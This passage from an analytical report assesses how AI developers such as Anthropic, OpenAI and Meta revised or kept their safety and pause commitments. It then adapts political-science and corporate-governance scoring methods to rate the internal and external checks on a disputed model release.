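Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Seoul deadline, and promised in it to stop developing any model with critical risks that the company could not reduce. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed Meta among four companies that had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. There is no public evidence that a Meta model had reached the critical level, so the pledge counts as rewritten before it applied. The institute's reviewers also thought that Meta had undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which an assessor who read only the policy would have missed.

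In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months. It missed the 10 May deadline and published the revised framework on 20 August, more than three months late. The delay mattered because xAI had released its flagship model, Grok 4, in July. In 2026 the institute's reviewers still found no procedure connecting the framework's thresholds to release decisions.

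### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined a series of capability levels and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The October 2024 version kept the commitment.

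On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Two weeks later it dropped the pause commitment. Crossing the threshold would not by itself have required a pause. It mainly required a written case that the model's misalignment risks were under control. But Anthropic knew it was approaching the point where its policy became stricter.

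Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its promises about delay now depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model as capable as Anthropic's | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
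| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Strong evidence that one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic has not promised to delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. It gives this situation as its reason for the rewrite, and an outsider may well think it the most likely one.

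The change involved the board as well as management. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees cannot veto a revision, so the board could have approved this one even if they had objected.

In November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In the February text, the threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The April version clarified that this means progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Crossing the threshold obliges the company to:

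- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems;
- systematically assess how its models behave, including by examining their internal workings;
- make its internal search for ways around its safeguards more effective than its public bug bounty programmes;
- publish its progress in risk reports that at least one disinterested outside expert reviews.

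The policy does not require Anthropic to pause at this threshold. It recommends that any company at this level be able to protect its models from theft by top-tier states, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally. An assessor should check these duties against the version in force on 10 November, since Anthropic had revised the policy three times by the end of May.

It is too early to class most of the duties. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and METR's reviews are evidence of outside scrutiny. The policy requires a risk report every three to six months, so the one after August's is due by February 2027. Anthropic has also promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. If Anthropic counts from the February rewrite, the first review is also due around February 2027.

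Some of the 2026 changes strengthened outside control. Since April, the trust has been able to request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewer. Under the February text, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks other companies already create. This would give the trustees a veto, but management writes the report and so has a lot of influence over whether this requirement applies.

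### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI had already loosened its framework before any model reached the framework's highest level. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI dropped a rule against releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, and added that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Dropping the rule was a smaller change than it sounds, because the rule rated the risk that remained after safeguards. Still, by June OpenAI had announced that its models were close to the "High" level in biology.

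Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The framework required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted at the time that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

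On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

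| Framework of April 2025 | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | Paused some work on Astra and continued the rest under new controls | Disputed |
| Before release, have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Judged its safeguards sufficient on 1 September | Kept, by its own judgement |
| "Expect" to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced a rewrite on 18 August, but mentioned no new version when it rated or released Astra | Forecast apparently not met |

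The first result depends on when the duty to halt began. OpenAI could argue that it began with the formal rating on 1 September, when the new safeguards were already in place. A critic could answer that the company had strong evidence on 7 August and kept developing the model while still working out the safeguards. The framework's wording favours the company's reading, because it requires extra safeguards, but not a halt, for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical.

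A separate question is whether OpenAI rewrote the rule before it applied. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a revision was under way, but OpenAI still assessed Astra under the existing definition of Critical. An assessor should compare the next version with the April 2025 text, especially for any change to the word "halt".

### Who caused the delay

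The delay to Astra was costly for OpenAI. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, models practise tasks and learn from scored results. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored work by about 20%. After Astra's release, only a small group of testers could initially use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

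OpenAI's own rules probably played a part, since the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the safeguards on internal use to the framework. But OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions under that framework, and none of the announcements credits the Safety and Security Committee with ordering a pause. The training pause also followed the Hugging Face attack and the scrutiny it brought. The public evidence therefore better supports the view that management made a costly decision under pressure than that the committee used a veto.

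OpenAI had shown similar caution earlier in the summer. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how it paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw failures that its usual tests had missed. This too seems to have been management's own choice. So does Anthropic's decision in the spring to limit its Mythos model to selected partners, though unconfirmed reports say its trustees encouraged it.

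The cause of GPT-5.6 Sol's delay in June is clearer, because the Trump administration asked for it. But no public promise by OpenAI required the delay, so the delay is evidence about the government's power rather than OpenAI's reliability.

It also matters who applies the framework from day to day. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). An assessor could ask who signed the Astra assessments and whom those people report to.

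### Bans on military use

A ban on military customers is easier to check than a capability threshold, because nobody has to interpret a test result. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 and won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025. Anthropic made exceptions for selected government agencies in mid-2024. Meta prohibited military use of its Llama models until November 2024, when it opened them to American national security agencies and their contractors. Google's weapons pledge, made after the Project Maven protests, lasted until February 2025.

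As far as outsiders can tell, all four bans count as "rewritten before it applied". The Future of Life Institute found that by 2026 all four companies were seeking defence partnerships. The companies generally argue that democracies need the best technology, which may be right. But the bans lasted only until management wanted defence customers, and nobody outside management could keep the bans in place.

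### The companies' reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic says it dropped its pause commitment because of a collective action problem, in which companies that each act sensibly on their own can leave everyone worse off. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

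This is a serious argument. A pause by one company might achieve little, and a promise that management expects to break is worse than none because it gives false reassurance. The conditional promises could also help if competitors made matching ones. However, Anthropic had competitors when it made the original promise in 2023, so their existence was not new information. The argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and any developer could believe that about itself.

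Developers have made other revisions because of new evidence or because rules proved hard to apply. In 2024 Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards at a certain level of autonomy because it no longer thought that level was dangerous enough. In 2026 it stopped listing specific controls for future models because it had found this too rigid, and began to ask instead for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. OpenAI removed its "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no practical role.

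These explanations are plausible, since nobody in 2023 knew how to test models that did not yet exist. But a promise to make a strong argument can be much harder to enforce than the commitment it replaced, because the company usually also judges whether its argument is strong. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the weakened pause pledges a "moving goalpost" and recommended measurable thresholds.

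Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now see safety commitments from any AI company as worthless. By the classes used here, the charge of broken commitments goes too far if it concerns the framework alone, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the framework and there is no public evidence that the duty to pause had already arisen. The charge is stronger for the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic and the other signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. That promise had no exception for careless competitors and is hard to reconcile with the 2026 policy.

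On 18 November 2026, two days before Anthropic's share sale closed, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

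The number of signatures is weak evidence about Anthropic's conduct. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably had different ideas of what a safe company would do. The organisers' point about the pause commitment is easier to check, and Anthropic's own documents confirm it. But the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges, so this criticism does not set Anthropic apart from them.

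## Combining the indicators into one assessment

An assessor may have dozens of findings about a company, from share counts to broken promises, and has to combine them into one assessment. Political scientists face the same problem when they rate how constrained a country's rulers are, as do finance researchers when they rate firms, and their measures offer some useful lessons.

### Scoring constraints on rulers

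The Polity project rates countries' political systems and scores the constraints on their chief executives from 1 to 7. The Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual* lists typical evidence for the odd-numbered levels and uses the even numbers for cases in between. The table gives one piece of that evidence for each odd-numbered level, with a rough equivalent for an AI developer.

| Level | Evidence in a government | Equivalent in a developer |
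|---|---|---|
| **1: unlimited authority** | The executive appoints most members of any body that could hold it to account, and can remove them at will | The chief executive's own votes decide who sits on the board |
| **3: slight to moderate limits** | The executive tries to change some constitutional restrictions and fails | The board refuses to let management loosen the safety framework |
| **5: substantial limits** | The legislature often modifies or defeats the executive's proposals | A safety committee often delays or changes launches |
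| **7: parity or subordination** | The executive needs the accountability group's continued support to stay in office | The board can dismiss the chief executive, and the dismissal lasts |

The scale can reasonably be applied to companies, because Polity uses Harry Eckstein and Ted Gurr's theory, which they meant to describe authority in any social unit. Meta fits the evidence for level 1, because Mark Zuckerberg's votes can elect or defeat every director. OpenAI's formal rules put it at level 7 in November 2023, but Sam Altman was back four days after the board dismissed him.

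The lesson from Polity is to score practice rather than written rules. The Center for Systemic Peace, which runs the project, says it covers political practices and not "promises or proclamations". The Center has placed the United States at level 1 since 20 January 2025, although the text of the constitution has not changed. Other scholars might well disagree with that score, since scoring practice always requires interpreting events.

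*Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) uses expert ratings from V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, to measure three kinds of accountability. Vertical accountability is to citizens, through elections and parties. Horizontal accountability is to other state institutions, such as courts and legislatures. Diagonal accountability comes from the media and civil society. For a developer, the rough counterparts are shareholder votes, oversight by a board or trust, and pressure from journalists and ratings.

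Lührmann and colleagues also distinguish answerability, which means having to explain oneself, from enforcement, which means facing rewards and punishments. Journalists can expose misconduct but cannot penalize it, so diagonal accountability depends on other institutions. An assessor should record separately who can demand an explanation from management and who can punish management.

### Counting vetoes

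A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. The World Bank has an index that counts them and adjusts for whether they are independent of one another, according to *Measures of Political Risk* (2016). The political economist Witold Henisz went further and derived the value of each veto from a simple model, which Henisz (2015), in *POLCON_2005 Codebook*, sets out as

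constraint = 1 − discretion.

Discretion is the range of new policies that every veto player would prefer to the existing one. A ruler who faces no veto players has a discretion of 1 and therefore a constraint of 0. This holds even if the ruler is moderate, because the ruler's preferences could change or someone else could take over.

Now add a legislature with a veto. The model places the ruler, the legislature and the existing policy at ¼, ½ and ¾ along a line from 0 to 1, in any order. There are six possible orders, which it treats as equally likely:

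- In two of them, the existing policy is in the middle. The ruler and the legislature want to move it in opposite directions, so they cannot agree on any change, and the constraint is 1.
- In the other four, both want to move it the same way. They agree on a range covering half the line, so the constraint is ½.

The average is (1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ½ + ½) / 6 = ⅔. An independent second chamber raises it to ⅘, so the first veto adds 0.67 and the second only 0.13.

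Henisz then adjusts for party loyalty. Let *F* be the probability that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties. With a single chamber,

constraint = ⅔ × *F* if the ruler's party controls the chamber, and

constraint = ⅔ × (1 − *F*) if the opposition does.

If *F* is ¼, meaning one party dominates, the constraint is ½ when that party opposes the ruler and ⅙ when it is the ruler's own. If everyone in the chamber belongs to the ruler's party, the constraint is 0, the same as if there were no legislature.

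A veto should count for less when management's allies hold it. OpenAI's charter gives powers to both the foundation's board and the company's board, but most of the foundation's directors sit on both. The two boards are therefore closer to one veto player than to two.

The model has gaps that matter for AI companies. For example, it leaves out who sets the agenda, and a developer's management often decides when a committee hears about a problem. Henisz also warns that a veto may not be a real threat today even if it is written into a constitution or has been used before. Researchers still use the index, and Wharton's *The Political Constraint Index (POLCON) Dataset* includes a 2025 release.

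### Counting clauses

The best-known index for firms is much simpler. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, in *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, looked for 24 provisions at about 1,500 large American firms in the 1990s. A firm got one point for each provision that strengthened management against shareholders, such as staggered terms for directors. A protection that came from both the firm's own rules and state law counted once.

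This method is transparent, and anyone with the documents can repeat it. It also seemed to measure something important, because between September 1990 and December 1999, an investor who bought the firms with the strongest shareholder rights and sold those with the weakest would have earned an extra 8.5% a year. Gompers and colleagues did not claim that the provisions caused the difference.

But the index records only whether a provision is present. A rule that requires 51% of the votes for a merger counts the same as one that requires 100%. Gompers and colleagues also left out every firm with two classes of common stock, because these firms' voting arrangements varied too much to compare. That exclusion would apply to Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and Anthropic. Ertimur and Patrick (2018) also point out in *Investor Driven Governance* that the index covers only shareholder protection, which is one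 part of governance.

A single clause can matter more than all the others together, so an assessor has to find the decisive clause instead of counting clauses. Meta elects all its directors every year, which would raise its score in a count, but Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each and decide the elections.

The counts behind the index were also unreliable. Nearly 20 years of research had relied on a commercial summary of company charters, which were supposed to be public. In *Cleaning Corporate Governance*, Frankenreiter, Hwang and colleagues (2021) checked the index against thousands of the original charters and estimated that it had an error rate above 80%. Correcting the errors substantially weakened the link with investment returns.

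### Why the method of adding matters

Suppose an assessor scores a company from 0 to 1 on three things. It gets 0.9 for disclosure, 0.8 for external audit and 0.1 for whether anyone outside management has the power to stop a decision. There are at least three ways to combine the scores:

- The average is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.60.
- The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.42.
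- The minimum is 0.10.

The company looks fairly well constrained by the first method and almost unconstrained by the last. The choice also affects which improvements earn credit.

| Method | Score now | If disclosure rises to 1.0 | If power to stop rises to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average** | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| **Geometric mean** | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| **Minimum** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

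If the indicators are averaged, a company gains as much from giving someone a little more power to stop it as from publishing a little more. Publishing is much easier, so a company that wants a higher score will publish more.

The United Nations faced this problem with its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that until 2010 the index used an average, which treated the three as perfect substitutes, and then switched to a geometric mean. NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* notes that under the new formula, an improvement counts for more where a country has less to begin with.

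The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that in both an average and a geometric mean, weights set the rate at which a surplus in one part of the assessment makes up for a deficit in another. Choosing that rate is a value judgement, even if the weights are equal. If no surplus should make up for a given deficit, changing the weights won't help, and the assessor needs a different method.

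An average suits indicators that can replace one another at a constant rate, such as expected fines. A company that expects fines of $30 million in one country and $10 million in another has about the same reason to obey as one that expects $20 million in each.

A **geometric mean** suits indicators that can partly make up for one another. For example, an auditor's skill and their access to a company can each partly make up for a shortfall in the other. But an auditor with no access can't learn anything, and a geometric mean is likewise zero if any indicator is zero.

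**Taking the minimum** of the scores suits indicators that matter only in combination, such as information and authority. To stop a dangerous release, a committee must know about the danger and have the power to veto the release. If it can only give advice, more information doesn't make up for the missing veto, so the lower score should set the result.

When separate bodies could each stop a release alone, their chances need to be combined by another method, because even an average understates their joint effect. If a regulator has a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous release and a safety committee independently has a 40% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 70%. The average is 45%, which is lower than the regulator's chance alone and would wrongly imply that adding the committee made the public less safe. If both bodies rely on the same test report from the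 company, they will often fail together, and the true figure will be closer to 50%.

An assessor can rate each check by its weakest part. They can then take the rating of the strongest check as the starting point for the overall assessment, and raise it for other checks only if those would not fail for the same reason.

### A release that the evaluators oppose

Suppose that in early December 2026 a company's own evaluators conclude that a new model is unsafe, but the chief executive wants to release it anyway. For each company, the table shows how the seven tests apply to the internal body, outside management, that is best placed to object. At Anthropic, this is the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the directors it chooses; at OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee; and at Meta, the board.

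| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | **Unknown.** No public rule sends every disputed release to the board. | **Unknown.** The contract that defines the committee's approval right is unpublished. | **Unknown.** No public rule sends a disputed release to the board. |
| **Information** | **Partial.** The trust can request outside reviews of risk reports, but has no known right to test results. | **Partial.** The committee has a right to safety information, but relies on management to supply it in time. | **Unknown.** A board committee oversees AI compliance, but nobody outside knows what test results it sees. |
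| **Authority** | **Partial.** The directors can overrule management, but the trustees can only replace directors. | **Pass.** The committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allow it. | **Partial.** A board can overrule executives, but Meta's framework gives it no power over deployment. |
| **Independence** | **Partial or pass.** The trustees own no shares and choose their successors, but one of their four board seats was empty on 7 October. | **Partial.** Altman is not a member, but several members also sit on the company's board. | **Fail.** Zuckerberg's votes can elect or defeat any director. |
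| **Consequence** | **Unknown.** The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but staff might side with the founders. | **Partial.** California can go to court over the 2025 memorandum, but staff defeated the board in 2023. | **Fail.** Directors who punished Zuckerberg could lose their seats. |
| **Durability** | **Unknown.** Founders and employees may together be able to overrule the trust. | **Partial.** The foundation's board can give up its rights after notifying California. | **Fail.** With 60.8% of the votes in April, Zuckerberg can choose directors who will rewrite the rules. |
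| **Use** | **Unknown.** There is only an unconfirmed claim about the Mythos model. | **Partial.** The committee requested two delays, at unknown cost. | **Unknown.** There is no public record either way. |

To turn this into a range, we score a pass as 1, a partial pass as 0.5 and a fail as 0, and let each unknown take any value from 0 to 1. These scores only rank the grades, so 0.5 does not mean half as likely to stop the release. The minimum leaves out the use test because past use is evidence that a check works, not something the check needs in order to work.

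| | Weakest of the other six tests | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 0 to 0.5 | 0.21 to 0.86 |
| **OpenAI** | 0 to 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| **Meta** | 0 | 0.07 to 0.50 |

The OECD recommends recalculating a score by other methods to see which conclusions hold. Meta has the lowest range by both methods, but the average overstates how constrained it is. The top of Meta's range would tie with the bottom of OpenAI's only because of good information and a clear trigger, which would not help directors whom Zuckerberg could replace. Meta's privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission protects the independence of one board committee but gives that committee no known power over releases.

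The order of Anthropic and OpenAI is not settled. They have the same range on the weakest link, for different reasons.

### The document that would change the result most

The most valuable missing document is the contract between OpenAI's foundation and the company, because Trigger is the only unknown for OpenAI. If the contract requires the committee's approval before every release, the bottom of OpenAI's range rises from 0 to 0.5. If it only lets the committee intervene, the result would be close to 0.

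Kolter's testimony does not rule out the bottom of the range, because the delays he described met no pushback, and in this scenario the chief executive is determined to go ahead.

Three of Anthropic's links are unknown, so no single document would raise the bottom of its range. An assessor would need the rule that determines which releases reach the board and the terms for overruling the trust, which may be in the charter or the trust agreement. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as "generally" having authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions. No document can settle the consequence test, because it depends on what the staff would do.

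However, one document could lower the top of Anthropic's range. If it shows that the founders and a modest share of employees can overrule the trust at short notice, Anthropic fails on durability and the range shrinks to 0.

Anthropic's result could also change without anyone amending a document. Lichtenberg reports that the founders' special share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their holding company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, which could change the assessment considerably.

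For Meta, no missing document would help much. Even proof that its directors see every test result would leave three fails in the table.

### Adding the checks from outside

Governments can also constrain all three companies. In this scenario, California's SB 53 would protect the evaluators if they reported a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, who could sue but not block the release. The European Commission could restrict or withdraw the model in Europe, though it has not publicly used that power. The US Commerce Department already used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

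Using the lowest test score as the overall score would understate how much the Commerce Department constrains developers. The department fails the trigger test because its officials can choose whether to act, so it would score 0, yet it forced a company to withdraw two products. When a check has overcome a company's resistance and caused it real losses, that record should outrank a score based on documents. The failed test still matters because it means nobody can count on the department to act next time.

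The assessor might conclude: "As of early December 2026, if a company's evaluators oppose a release, the internal checks on that release range from none to moderate at Anthropic and OpenAI, and are close to none at Meta. The strongest proven check on all three is the US government, which may or may not intervene." This is less satisfying than a score of 0.57, but readers can see what would change the conclusion.

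### Errors to expect

An assessment can count the same check more than once. A safety framework, for example, can appear as a published policy, a point in a transparency index, a grade in a safety index and a statement of compliance with SB 53, but these are four reports of one document. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate Bayes' rule, a published policy raised the chance that a firm was constrained from 30% to 36%. An assessor who treated the four reports as independent evidence of the same strength would reach 54%, and would conclude from a single document that the firm was probably constrained.

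Two indicators can be correlated and still measure different things. In an OECD example, measures of firms that use the internet and firms that have a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, but they might still capture different aspects of readiness for online business. Instead of relying on correlation, an assessor can ask whether one event would remove both checks. If Zuckerberg replaced Meta's board, every board committee would change too, so the board and its committees count as one check.

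**Treating missing information as a negative result.** V-Dem's researchers had no ratings of how well the legislature questioned the government in some countries, because those countries had no legislature. Since they knew why the ratings were missing, they could reasonably treat the gap as a sign of weak accountability. An assessor who finds nothing about a company's safety committee usually doesn't know why. An assessor who had failed OpenAI's committee on the use test in November 2025, when its record was still confidential, would have had to correct the result after Kolter's testimony six months later.

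A company shouldn't get credit for silence either. Polity's coders mark a score as tenuous when they cannot assign it with confidence, and an assessor can do the same. If a company has had several chances to answer a simple question and still hasn't, that is worth recording beside the "unknown", with the dates.

A company's grades can depend on which decision is being assessed. If the question is whether to train a more capable model, OpenAI's grade for authority changes from pass to unknown, because the committee's documented power concerns releases. The bottom of OpenAI's range would stay at 0 even if a contract required the committee's approval for every release. Anthropic's grade for authority stays the same, since its directors can overrule management at any stage.

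Some pressures change direction, as the US government's pressure on Anthropic did in 2026, and a single score for "government oversight" would hide the change. The title of an assessment should therefore include the company, the decision and the date.
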